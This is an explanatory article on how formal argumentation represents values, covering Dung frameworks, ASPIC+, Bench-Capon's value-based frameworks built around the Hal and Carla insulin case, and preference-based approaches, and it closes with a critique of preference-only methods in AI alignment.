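# Representing values explicitly in formal argumentation about ethical action

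## What does it mean for a formal language to treat values as first-class citizens?

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that models reasoning as a contest between arguments. A program collects or builds arguments for and against a claim, records which of them conflict, and works out which ones it can accept together. The field grew out of nonmonotonic logic, the study of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, and researchers have applied it to law, medicine and negotiation between software agents.

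Many arguments about what to do rest on values, which are abstract standards such as life, privacy or fairness by which people judge actions and outcomes. The designer of an argumentation system can keep values outside the formal language and use them only to rank the arguments expressed in it. Alternatively, the designer can give the language terms for values. An argument can then include the claim that an action protects privacy, other arguments can support or attack that claim, and the conclusion can serve as a reason in further arguments. Such a language treats values as "first-class citizens", a term from programming.

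Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, introduces the subject with a disagreement about a newspaper. One person argues that the paper may not publish information about a politician's health, because it concerns the politician's private life and the politician objects. The other accepts these reasons but disagrees, because the politician is a cabinet minister, the illness might affect the minister's work, and newspapers may publish information of public significance. In classical logic, this reply would not affect the first argument, since a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when someone adds more. But in ordinary argument the first speaker has to answer it, and does so by arguing that the illness will probably not affect the minister's work, so the privacy principle takes priority in this case.

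### Hal, Carla and reasoning about what to do

A well-known example in work on values and argument concerns two diabetics. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, took it from the legal theorists Coleman and Christie. Hal loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he hurries to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, and he goes in and uses some of her insulin without asking. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation. In the usual version, Hal first checks that Carla has plenty, which keeps any danger to her life out of the discussion.

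Coleman and Christie judge Hal after the event, but Hal has to decide beforehand whether to take the insulin, which is his only way to survive. That is practical reasoning, which Atkinson and Wyner (2013), in *The Value of Values*, define as reasoning about what to do. It differs from reasoning about what is true in what the philosopher John Searle called direction of fit. A belief has to fit the world, while an action changes the world to fit what someone wants. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *Value-based Argumentation* that there is only one actual world, so a question of fact has a right answer even when nobody knows it. But there are many possible futures, and two people who agree on every fact can reasonably want different ones.

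Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, give the example of Trevor and Katie, who must choose how to travel to a conference in Paris. Trevor wants to fly because it is quickest, while Katie wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. Their conclusions conflict, yet neither can deny the other's reason, and Katie can sensibly say that they should take the train even though the plane is quicker. Factual disputes are different, because if one argument shows that the train left at noon, an argument that it left at one must contain a mistake.

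### Values, goals, norms and preferences

A *value*, one of four easily confused terms in this field, is an abstract standard for judging actions and outcomes. Atkinson and Wyner list five features: a value is a belief about what is desirable, tied to emotion; it motivates people; it applies across situations; it serves as a criterion for judging behaviour and events; and it is ranked by importance relative to other values. Bench-Capon and Atkinson warn against confusing a value in this sense with a numerical measure of an argument's strength, certainty or probability. Their main examples of values are liberty, equality and fraternity.

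A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent tries to bring about. Hal's goal is to have insulin in his blood before he falls into a coma, and the value of life makes that goal worth having. Older accounts of practical reasoning did not distinguish goals from values. In a standard modern version of Aristotle's practical syllogism, a traveller has to be in London at 4.15, knows that the 2.30 train will arrive in time, and concludes that the 2.30 is the train to catch. The syllogism does not explain why the traveller wants to be in London or how much it matters. People can also share a goal but disagree over values. On the Paris trip, Trevor and Katie both want to reach the conference, but they differ over speed and comfort on the way.

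A *norm* is a rule that requires, permits or forbids an action, such as the rule against taking other people's property without asking. Norms usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations, and Atkinson and Wyner use this to distinguish them from values. Hal can break the norm about property and still care about property, for instance by paying Carla back.

A *preference ordering* ranks options, outcomes or arguments without recording the reasons for the ranking. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, give the example of someone who prefers apples to oranges. The reason may be the taste, which is closer to what the person values than "having apples" is. A *value ordering* ranks the values themselves, for example life above property. It is total if it ranks every pair of values and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked.

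### Dung's framework

Most of the field builds on the argumentation framework, introduced in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). A framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which, so it can be drawn as dots with arrows between them. It leaves out the arguments' contents.

Bench-Capon reconstructs Coleman's view of the insulin case as three arguments:

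- A: Hal is justified, because a person may use the property of others to save their own life.
- B: Hal acts wrongly, because he infringes Carla's property rights.
- C: Hal compensates Carla, so he does not infringe her rights.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Dung uses the notion of defence to determine which arguments survive. A set of arguments defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of the set attacks that attacker. X is then called *acceptable* with respect to the set.

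The *grounded extension* is the most cautious set of arguments that a reasoner can accept. For a finite framework, we can compute it by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding the arguments that the current set defends. Let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attacker, and C is the only one, so F(∅) = {C}. The set {C} defends C, and it also defends A, because C attacks B, A's only attacker. C is therefore said to "reinstate" A, and F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again gives F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the grounded extension is {A, C}.

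A *preferred extension* is as large a position as a reasoner can hold without contradiction while still answering every attack. A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member, and *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Of the eight subsets of the three arguments, five are conflict-free: ∅, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}. The set {A} is not admissible because it does not defend A against B, and {B} is not admissible because it does not defend B against C. Of the three that remain, {A, C} contains the other two, so it is the only preferred extension. Under this extension, Hal may take the insulin and must compensate Carla, which Bench-Capon takes to be Coleman's own position.

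The cautious and the bold method agree here, but they can differ when arguments attack each other in a circle. Suppose Hal has no money, so that C drops out, and A and B now attack each other because one is for taking the insulin and the other is against it. Each argument has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}. A sceptical reasoner, who accepts an argument only if every preferred extension contains it, accepts nothing. A credulous reasoner, who accepts an argument if at least one preferred extension contains it, may accept A or may accept B, and finds nothing in the framework that favours either. Suspending judgement may be right for a question of fact, but Hal cannot do so, because doing nothing means leaving the insulin where it is.

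### Arguments with parts: ASPIC+

In Dung's framework, someone has to specify which arguments attack which. For a program to find the attacks itself, the arguments need internal structure, and the best-known system for this is ASPIC+. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, describe it as a framework for specifying systems. The user chooses a logical language, premises, rules and a ranking of arguments, and ASPIC+ defines how these combine.

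Premises are of two kinds. *Axioms* are certain, and no argument can attack them; *ordinary premises* are open to attack. Rules come in two kinds as well. A *strict* rule, written with →, guarantees its conclusion whenever its conditions hold. A *defeasible* rule, written with ⇒, only creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, as "birds fly" does. An argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules until it reaches a conclusion. A small model of Hal's choice could look like this:

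- Axiom: *carlas* (the insulin belongs to Carla)
- Ordinary premise: *dying* (Hal will die without the insulin)
- Strict rule: *carlas* → ¬*hals* (what belongs to Carla does not belong to Hal)
- Defeasible rule d1: *dying* ⇒ *take*
- Defeasible rule d2: ¬*hals* ⇒ ¬*take*

The program uses *dying* and d1 to build an argument for taking the insulin, and *carlas*, the strict rule and d2 to build an argument against taking it.

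An opponent can attack an argument in three places. *Undermining* attacks an ordinary premise. For example, if Hal has a spare dose in his car, it is false that he will die without Carla's. *Rebutting* attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule, and the arguments for *take* and ¬*take* rebut each other. *Undercutting* attacks the step from premise to conclusion without denying the conclusion. If Carla once told Hal to help himself whenever he was in need, then d2, the rule about other people's property, does not apply to him, but this alone does not show that he should take anything. An opponent cannot rebut or undercut a strict step, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find fault with something earlier in the argument.

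Preferences enter at the next stage, where ASPIC+ distinguishes attacks, which are conflicts, from defeats, which are attacks that succeed. Undercutting attacks always succeed. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the part of the argument it targets, which may be the whole argument, is strictly preferred to the attacker. The defeats then become the arrows of a Dung framework, and the calculation runs as before. In Hal's model, if the arguments for *take* and ¬*take* rank equally, they defeat each other. The grounded extension then contains only the arguments for *dying*, *carlas* and ¬*hals*, while one preferred extension adds *take* and the other adds ¬*take*. If the argument for taking the insulin ranks higher, only its attack succeeds, and the single resulting extension includes *take*.

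The user may rank arguments in any way, but Modgil and Prakken define two methods that start from priorities among rules and premises. Their example is a professor who snores in a university library. Under a weak rule, snoring counts as misbehaviour; under a strong rule, misbehaviour is a ground for denying access; and under a rule of middling strength, professors keep their access. The *last-link* method compares only the last defeasible rule in each argument, so the strong rule outranks the middling one and the professor is denied access. The *weakest-link* method compares all the uncertain elements, including the weak rule about snoring and the premise that the professor snored, which ranks below the premise about being a professor, so the professor keeps access. Some writers hold that the last-link method suits legal and other normative rules, while the weakest-link method suits generalisations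 about the world. For Hal, the last-link method would compare only d1 with d2.

A careless choice of rules or ranking can produce an extension whose conclusions contradict one another. Modgil and Prakken (2018) show in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* that, under certain assumptions, a generalised version of the framework satisfies the usual rationality requirements, including consistency of the accepted conclusions.

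### First-class citizens

Programmers call something a first-class citizen of a language when a program can use it like ordinary data, for example by storing it in a variable, passing it to a function, or returning it as a result. Numbers are first-class in almost every language. Functions are first-class in Python, where a program can even put them in a list. In many older languages, a program could do little with a function except call it.

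In logic, a first-class citizen is an item that has a name in the object language, the language in which arguments are written, as opposed to the machinery that evaluates them. Formulas can contain the name, and the system can reason from and to those formulas just as it does with facts and actions. ASPIC+ has items of both kinds. Its inference rules are part of the machinery, but a defeasible rule can have a name that is itself a formula. Undercutting depends on this, because an argument can conclude ¬d2 only if the language can express the rule's name, d2. The ranking of arguments has no name in the basic system. The user supplies it in advance, and no argument can support or challenge it.

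### Four ways to write Hal's choice

A designer can leave values out altogether. If nothing opposes it, the rule *dying* ⇒ *take* makes Hal take the insulin. The designer may well have written the rule out of concern for life, but the program contains no term for life, so anyone reading the code would have to guess the motive. Morgan and Wyner describe a working program by Arias and colleagues that models the allocation of school places. Its purpose is to improve educational equality, but none of its propositions represents equality. They cover matters such as whether a pupil has passed a grade threshold or has a disability.

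At the next level the designer adds a bare ranking of actions, *take* ≻ *leave*. This resolves the deadlock between A and B but doesn't represent the reason for it. The same ranking would fit Hal whether he puts life above property, dislikes Carla, or has never thought about property at all. It also covers no other choice, so if Hal next has to decide whether to drive through a red light to reach a hospital, the designer must supply another ranking.

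The third level labels each argument with a value, such as val(A) = *life* and val(B) = *property*. A separate ordering, *life* ≻ *property*, then determines which attacks succeed. Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework is built on this idea and gives each audience its own ordering of the values. One ordering covers many choices, because any new argument labelled *life* takes that value's rank. Whoever builds the model assigns the labels. The program can use them but cannot construct arguments to justify them.

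At the fourth level, the connection between an action and a value becomes a formula, such as *promotes*(*take*, *life*) or *demotes*(*take*, *property*). An action promotes a value if it serves the value and demotes it if it sets the value back. The program can now derive the connection, for example with the rule *dying* ⇒ *promotes*(*take*, *life*), and use it as a premise for the conclusion *take*. If the insulin has expired, an argument for ¬*promotes*(*take*, *life*) rebuts that premise, and the case for taking the insulin fails unless another argument supports it. The program can also search for other actions that promote life and find that calling an ambulance is one of them.

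A modeller who works with labels can still represent a dispute about whether an action serves a value, by adding an argument such as "the insulin has expired and will not save Hal" and drawing an arrow from it to A. Bench-Capon does much the same when he lets the fact that Carla has plenty of insulin attack the argument that Hal endangers her life. But a person has to notice the conflict and draw the arrow. With formulas, the program finds the attack unaided, because the conflict between *promotes*(*take*, *life*) and its negation is part of the language.

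Values can also be first-class to different degrees. A language might be able to express that taking the insulin promotes life, but leave the ranking of life above property to a mechanism outside the language. A richer language would also have a formula for the ranking and allow arguments about it. Representing the newspaper quarrel requires something like this, since the first speaker's last move is an argument about which of two principles has priority.

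### How researchers represent values

Morgan and Wyner surveyed the literature to find out which kinds of value representation researchers use. They searched Web of Science, ScienceDirect and Scopus with a query that required the phrase "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation" along with terms for AI, logic and behaviour. They also picked articles by hand from two workshops, Value Engineering in AI (VALE) and Computational Machine Ethics. They kept open-access computer science articles in English from 2000 onwards and judged relevance by title and abstract. Of 399 candidates, 57 remained, including 30 from Scopus and 16 from VALE.

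Many of these articles use the word "value" without defining it, either because the writers take the meaning for granted or because they leave it for later users to define. Among the articles that do define it, Morgan and Wyner find rough agreement on "abstract principles that guide behaviour". Several articles borrow a list of ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A goal is commonly understood as a state of affairs the agent wants to bring about, but some systems have no goals. In those systems, the agent picks whichever next action best fits its values, and may reach a good final state without having aimed for it. Such an agent cannot accept a poor step now for the sake of a better result later, because it does not reason about later results.

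On representation, Morgan and Wyner draw their main line between implicit and explicit. Counting the articles they list under each heading gives this division:

| How the system represents values | Articles | What it would look like for Hal |
|---|---|---|
| Implicitly, through behaviour alone | 4 | a rule that makes him take the insulin |
| As states or objects | 36 | *life* and *property* as members of a set of values |
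| As functions | 12 | a function that scores each outcome for how well it serves life |
| As numbers | 4 | a weight for life and a weight for property |

The lists cover 53 of the 57 articles, and three articles appear under two headings. Some of the explicit systems also order the values. Morgan and Wyner cite six articles with partial orderings and three with total orderings.

Implicit representation may be more common than the small number in the first row suggests. A search for "value-based reasoning" will miss most systems whose designers never mention values, and Morgan and Wyner also exclude work on argumentation with bare preferences because it does not consider values explicitly. The 36 articles in the second row include Bench-Capon's article on Hal and Carla because his framework contains a set of values, although those values only label the arguments. An "object" in Morgan and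 Wyner's sense can therefore be at either the third or the fourth level.

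## How does argumentation work when values serve only to rank arguments?

If Hal has no money to compensate Carla, the arguments for and against taking the insulin attack each other, and Dung's framework gives no ground for choosing between them. The value-based argumentation framework, which Bench-Capon first presented in 2002 and set out in a journal article in 2003, adds a value for each argument and a ranking of values for each audience. An audience that ranks life above property therefore accepts the argument for taking the insulin, while one with the opposite ranking accepts the argument against.

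### Arguments and their audiences

The idea comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who worked on law and wrote *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. Perelman held that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on its audience. People can disagree about a decision without making a logical error, because they may differ over which rule applies, which ends matter or what a value means.

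Bench-Capon illustrates this with taxation, where one side wants higher taxes to promote equality and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. As with Trevor and Katie's trip to Paris, neither side disputes the other's reasons, so only a choice between the two values can settle the dispute. Judges often face such choices when precedent leaves them free. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that almost a fifth of US Supreme Court decisions between 2000 and 2018 were five to four, and they do not consider the dissenters irrational, since the minority publishes its reasons too.

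In Bench-Capon's account, a practical argument recommends an action in certain circumstances because it would promote some good. An opponent can deny the circumstances, deny that the action would promote the good, or propose an incompatible action that promotes the same good. Factual arguments face similar attacks, but an opponent of a practical argument can also deny that the good is worth promoting, or favour an incompatible action because it promotes a more important good. In the 2003 framework, Bench-Capon concentrates on disputes about importance and assumes that everyone accepts the values involved as good.

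### The definition

A value-based argumentation framework has five parts, ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩:

- AR is a finite set of arguments.
- *attacks* is a relation on AR, and no argument attacks itself.
- V is a non-empty set of values.
- val is a function that gives each argument exactly one value from V.
- P is the set of audiences, each of which has its own ordering of V.

An argument A defeats an argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value ranks higher, both arguments have the same value, or the audience has no preference between the two values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who cannot afford both a holiday and a new car. The argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but if Sarah prefers the holiday, she can ignore the attack and keep her old car.

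To find out what an audience accepts, a program deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and treats the rest as an ordinary Dung framework.

### Hal and Carla before two audiences

In Coleman's version of the insulin case, argument A (Hal is justified) has the value life, while B (Hal infringes Carla's rights) and C (Hal compensates Carla) have the value property. B attacks A, and C attacks B. If an audience ranks life first, B's attack on A fails. If an audience ranks property first, the attack could succeed, but C defeats B. Both audiences therefore accept A and C.

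Christie does not want to insist on compensation, and so adds an argument D with the value life. According to D, Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty, and if he need not pay when he is poor, he need not when he is rich either. D attacks C. An audience that puts life first accepts A, B and D, so Hal may take the insulin and owes nothing. For an audience that puts property first, D's attack on C fails and Hal still has to pay. In Dung's framework without values, D would defeat C, which would leave B to defeat A. Adding the argument against compensation would therefore defeat the case for taking the insulin.

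Someone who wants Hal to pay might reply with a property-based argument E, that poverty is no defence for theft. E attacks D but does not save C, because the attack fails if life ranks first, and C already resists D if property ranks first. A life-based argument F, that Hal endangers Carla's life, has more effect. F attacks A, the argument for saving Hal's life, and C attacks F on the ground that proper compensation removes the danger. C's attack succeeds only if property ranks above life, so an audience that puts property first accepts A, while one that puts life first now rejects it.

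Bench-Capon removes this odd result by adding a fact. Let G be the argument that Carla has plenty of insulin. G attacks F and has the special value *fact*, which every audience must rank first, because ranking life above fact would be wishful thinking. The table shows what each audience accepts as the dispute grows. It omits E, which makes no difference to A, B or C.

| Arguments in play | Life above property | Property above life |
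|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C |
| A, B, C, D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D, F | B, D, F | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D, F, G | A, B, D, G | A, C, D, G |

If it is uncertain whether Carla has enough, a further factual argument H denies G, and the two attack each other. Both have the value *fact*, so no ordering of the values decides between them. An audience that puts life first then has two preferred extensions, one with A and one with F. Bench-Capon concludes that a speaker can be sure of persuading a determined opponent of an argument only if the argument is acceptable under every ordering of the values and every way of settling the facts.

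### What every audience accepts

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. Bench-Capon usually uses the second term only for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject. An argument that no audience accepts is *indefensible*. In the last row of the table, A, D and G are objectively acceptable, B and C are subjectively acceptable, and F is indefensible. Two people who disagree about life and property can therefore agree that Hal may take the insulin.

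Dung's framework alone is not enough to identify the objectively acceptable arguments. Suppose that X attacks Y, Y attacks Z and Z attacks X, and that X promotes life while Y and Z promote property. Without values, the only preferred extension is empty. With values, X is objectively acceptable. If life ranks first, Z's attack on X fails. If property ranks first, X's attack on Y fails, so Y defeats Z and X is still accepted.

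Conversely, adding values can make an otherwise acceptable argument indefensible. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, describe an argument with two attackers, each of which has an attacker of its own. Without values, both attackers are defeated and the argument survives. If one attacker has the value life and the other the value property, and each one's own attacker has the other value, the result changes. Whichever value an audience ranks first, the attacker with that value resists its own attacker and defeats the original argument.

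Bench-Capon proves that a value ordering also gives each audience exactly one preferred extension, which is not empty, if every cycle of attacks contains at least two values. In any such cycle, an argument with the value that the audience ranks lowest in the cycle attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value. The attack fails, which breaks the cycle. With no cycles left, the step-by-step method for the grounded extension settles the status of every argument. The grounded and preferred extensions then coincide, so cautious and bold reasoners accept the same arguments.

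Bench-Capon and colleagues state the result only for total orderings. If an audience does not rank life against property, both attacks in Hal's original deadlock succeed, and both extensions return. An ordering also cannot help when two arguments that attack each other share a value, as when two patients need the same dose. Bench-Capon regards such cycles as a sign of flawed reasoning, or as dilemmas that people should resolve before they put the arguments forward. This restriction is serious because emergency doctors regularly have to choose between one life and another.

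### From values to a bare ranking

Amgoud and Cayrol (1998), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-Based Argumentation*, had already developed a simpler approach. A preference-based argumentation framework consists of arguments, attacks between them, and a ranking of the arguments themselves. A defeats B if A attacks B and B is not strictly preferred to A. The ranking can have any basis. For example, one argument may be preferred to another because it rests on more certain beliefs, uses more specific evidence, or promotes a more important value.

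Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, relate the two approaches. A fixed audience's value ordering determines exactly one ranking of the arguments, which in turn determines exactly one Dung framework. For an audience that puts life first, A, D and F share the top rank, and B and C share the bottom one. The program can then discard the values, since the ranking determines which attacks succeed. Kaci and van der Torre also prove that any two value-based frameworks that yield the same ranking for a fixed audience differ only in the names of the values. We could replace "life" with "red" and "property" with "blue" throughout without changing any extension.

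The resulting Dung framework contains everything needed to compute what this audience accepts, and any ordinary argumentation solver can process it. But it omits the reasons for the ranking and the attacks that failed. For an audience that puts life first, the arrow from B to A disappears, so the framework no longer shows that Carla's property rights were raised as an objection to A. The original attacks may even be impossible to recover. Kaci and van der Torre show that a single defeat of B by A can come from a one-way attack between equally ranked arguments or from a mutual attack in which A ranks higher.

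### What the labels still do across audiences

The collapse applies to one audience at a time. Kaci and van der Torre stress that a preference-based framework has only one ranking, so it has no equivalent of objective or subjective acceptance. A modeller could supply a separate ranking for each audience, but unrelated rankings would lose a constraint that the labels impose. If an audience moves life above property, every argument labelled *life* has to move with it.

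Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, make this constraint precise. They study disputes in which circumstances, such as the stage of a procedure, switch individual attacks on or off. One assignment of values, with a total ordering for each context, can reproduce such a pattern exactly when it is possible to divide the arguments into groups that meet four conditions:

- Attacks within a group succeed in every context.
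- In any one context, the attacks from one group on another all succeed or all fail.
- If two groups attack each other, then in each context the attacks in one direction succeed and those in the other direction fail.
- In no context do the resulting preferences between groups form a circle.

Hal's case illustrates the second condition. When B attacks A and when C attacks F, the attacking argument is labelled with property and its target with life. With these labels, both attacks succeed or both fail for any given audience.

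Sadowski and Chudziak also give a pattern across two contexts that no single assignment of values can produce, although each context on its own fits some assignment. Three arguments attack one another in a circle. In the first context all three attacks succeed, which a total ordering allows only if the three arguments share a value. In the second context one of the attacks fails, which cannot happen between arguments with the same value.

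With three arguments and one context, values can reproduce 54.9 per cent of all possible patterns. The share falls to 10.5 per cent with two contexts and 0.18 per cent with four, and with five arguments and two contexts it is about 0.003 per cent. A claim to follow a fixed set of values across cases is therefore substantive, because most possible patterns of behaviour would refute it. The figures do not show how often values would fit real disputes, which are not random patterns. The names of the values still make no difference, because in Sadowski and Chudziak's proof each value is simply a group of arguments, and any label would do for it.

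Labels also let an observer infer a value ordering from the arguments an audience accepts. Someone who accepts A, B and D together, although B attacks A, must rank life above property. Bench-Capon and colleagues give an algorithm that finds an audience for a given set of accepted arguments, or reports that none exists. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for rankings of arguments without value labels in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, and find that a program can usually decide efficiently whether a suitable ranking exists. However, only an inferred value ordering can be applied to new arguments.

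### Arguments that promote several values

In the 2003 framework each argument has exactly one value, which is often unrealistic. For example, an argument that Hal should take the insulin and leave money on the table promotes both life and property. Kaci and van der Torre allow for this by mapping each value to the set of arguments that promote it, so an argument can belong to several sets or to none.

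"Life above property" then compares two sets of arguments, and Kaci and van der Torre distinguish three readings:

- Every argument for life outranks every argument for property.
- At least one argument for life outranks every argument for property.
- Every argument for life outranks at least one argument for property.

Bench-Capon's framework uses the first reading, which fails if one argument promotes both values, since that argument would have to outrank itself. Kaci and van der Torre focus on the other two readings. Neither of these determines the whole ranking, so they add a default rule to each. With the second reading, each argument takes the highest rank that the stated preferences allow, which they call the optimistic default. With the third, each argument takes the lowest rank allowed, which they call the pessimistic default.

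The choice of default can change the outcome. Suppose that one argument promotes life, one promotes property and one promotes privacy, and that the only stated preference puts life above property. The arguments for property and privacy attack each other. The optimistic rule ranks privacy level with life, and therefore above property, so the privacy argument wins. The pessimistic rule ranks privacy level with property, so the conflict stays unresolved and the grounded extension contains neither argument.

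Kaci and van der Torre's main example concerns someone who wants to watch a football match the night before an exam. The stated preferences put health above short-term pleasure, education above enjoyment, and social life above being alone. One argument for watching, that the person wants to discuss the match with friends the next day, promotes both enjoyment and social life. Under the optimistic rule, the argument about preparing for the exam ranks higher and defeats it, so the person should not watch. If the stated preferences are consistent, the method again produces a single ranking of arguments, and from it a single Dung framework. Fixing the preferences therefore leads to the same collapse as before, although different sets of preferences can now yield the same ranking without being renamings of one another.

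### Accepting arguments that conflict

In the table of Hal's case, an audience that puts life first accepts both that Hal is justified and that Hal acts wrongly, although the second claim attacks the first. Amgoud and Vesic (2014), in *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, object that deleting attacks can make a reasoner accept arguments that contradict each other. In their example, an expert argues that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a three-year-old replies that Stradivari did not make it. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but the expert's is stronger, so the attack disappears and the reasoner accepts both.

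The problem arises only with one-way attacks, since deleting one half of a mutual attack leaves the other half in place. Amgoud and Vesic propose to reverse a failed attack instead of deleting it, so that the expert's argument defeats the child's. Zaninotto and colleagues compare four methods in the literature. Applied to the violin, they give four different results:

| What happens when a weaker argument attacks a stronger one | Defeats | What the reasoner can accept |
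|---|---|---|
| The attack disappears | none | both arguments together |
| The attack changes direction | expert defeats child | the expert's argument |
| The attack disappears only if the stronger argument attacks back | child defeats expert | the child's argument |
| A reverse attack appears, and the original stays unless the stronger argument attacks back | each defeats the other | either argument, but not both |

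Deletion is the most common of the four methods, according to *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022). It is also the only one that lets the reasoner accept both arguments.

Modgil and Prakken offer a different repair. They think the mistake is to let preferences decide whether two arguments are compatible. If one argument attacks another, the two conflict even when one is stronger. In their revised definition, a set is conflict-free only if no member attacks another, and defeats matter only for deciding whether the set can defend its members. They also argue that preferences should be applied to arguments with internal structure. In the violin example, the expert's argument contains a smaller one, that Stradivari made the violin, which directly contradicts the child's claim. ASPIC+ can represent this smaller argument and let it defeat the child's,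 whereas an abstract framework contains it only if the modeller adds it.

Bench-Capon and colleagues defend deletion for practical reasoning. Accepting an argument together with one that attacks it means something like "even though y, I will accept x". For example, lower taxes would encourage enterprise, but equality matters more. To prevent the agent from acting on incompatible recommendations, they let it act only on *effective* arguments, which are accepted arguments whose own attacks all succeed. Given arguments A, B, C and D, an audience that ranks life highest accepts A, B and D, but B is not effective because its attack on A fails. Hal acts on A and D, so he takes the insulin and does not pay.

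Reversing the failed attack would lead to the same action, since A would defeat B and leave A and D. But the claim that Hal infringes Carla's rights would then disappear from the accepted arguments. Deletion keeps it as a real drawback that something more important outweighs, which seems to describe Hal's situation better. Deletion is plainly the wrong method for the violin, because Stradivari either made the instrument or did not. The objection to deletion is therefore much stronger for questions of fact than for questions of what to do.

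### Measuring agreement between audiences

Objective acceptance is a demanding standard, since one dissenting audience defeats it. Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, measure partial agreement instead. Their method compares two positions by the share of arguments that are accepted in both or left out of both.

In the paper's example, *a* and *b* attack each other, *c* attacks *b*, and *d* attacks *c*. Each argument has its own value. The first agent prefers *a*'s value to *b*'s and accepts {*a*, *d*}. The second has the opposite preference and accepts {*b*, *d*}. The third prefers *c*'s value to *d*'s and accepts {*a*, *c*, *d*}. If the group adopts {*a*, *d*}, the first agent's satisfaction is 1. The second agrees with the group only about *c* and *d*, so its satisfaction is 1/2. The third disagrees only about *c*, so its satisfaction is 3/4.

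Kampik and Nieves define three degrees of agreement for a group. *Minimal* agreement is the highest satisfaction that a joint position can guarantee every agent, here 1/2. *Mean* and *median* agreement are the highest mean and median satisfaction that any position achieves, here both 3/4. Kampik and Nieves also measure how much a single value contributes to a disagreement by removing every preference that involves it. Removing the preferences about *b*'s value raises minimal agreement from 1/2 to 3/4, so a mediator would do well to start with that value.

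The third agent accepts both *c* and *d*, although *d* attacks *c*. The measure counts this agent as agreeing with the other two about *d*, even though they treat *d* as a reason to reject *c* and the third agent does not. Two agents can therefore be counted as agreeing on an argument while disagreeing about what follows from it.

Kampik and Nieves implemented the method in Java and tested it on randomly generated frameworks with three agents. When they added new arguments to a dispute, median agreement changed least and minimal agreement changed most, so a group can remain in broad agreement while one member diverges. In frameworks of 5 to 20 arguments, removing a single value typically changed agreement by no more than a tenth of the largest possible amount. But they gave every argument its own value, so the test frameworks are effectively preference-based. In a dispute like Hal's, where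 two values cover six arguments, changing one preference can affect several attacks at once, so a single value could have a much larger impact.

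## What does a preference ordering leave out?

For a single audience, a program can turn value labels such as *life* and *property* into a ranking of arguments and then discard the labels. Many AI developers start with a ranking and never have labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A program fits a reward function to these comparisons, so that preferred answers get higher scores, and the developers train the model to produce answers that score well. People may have reasons for their choices, but the program uses only the choices to fit the reward function.

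Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist" and argue that preferences represent human values poorly. To find out how common the approach is, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and only 9 per cent based values on principles. However, Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations to four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The sample therefore leans towards research that uses preferences, so the figures probably overstate how common the practice is in AI as a whole.

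### A ranking without its reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three things a preference for one option over another can mean: the person is disposed to choose it, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. None of these includes a reason for the preference. Philosophers call a concept like preference "thin" because it conveys only that one thing is better than another. "Thick" concepts such as health, beauty and humour also describe what they evaluate. Someone who calls a meal healthy both recommends it and tells us something about its ingredients.

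Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a ranking does not record how values are connected. It cannot easily represent the claim that honesty matters because it makes trust possible, or that a parent looks after their health in order to be there for the children. The two articles share some authors, so they are not independent support for each other.

The ranking *take* ≻ *leave* is enough to make Hal's program take the insulin, but it doesn't give Carla a reason when she comes home and asks why. "Taking it ranked higher" only repeats the decision, while "it saved a life, and you had plenty" gives her two claims she can check.

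Explicit values show Carla which considerations counted, so she can dispute whether each one applied. But a fixed ordering of values doesn't explain why life outranks property. A defender of preference orderings can fairly object that the unexplained ranking has only moved from actions to values.

### Two carers and a third option

Suppose Ruth and Owen look after Mrs Ellis, who lives alone and sometimes falls at night. They can put a camera in her bedroom for a nurse to watch all night, or they can send someone to look in on her and chat if she is awake. The methods are equally safe, and both carers prefer the visit. Ruth's reason is privacy, because a short visit intrudes less than a camera that runs all night. Owen's reason is company, which a camera does not provide.

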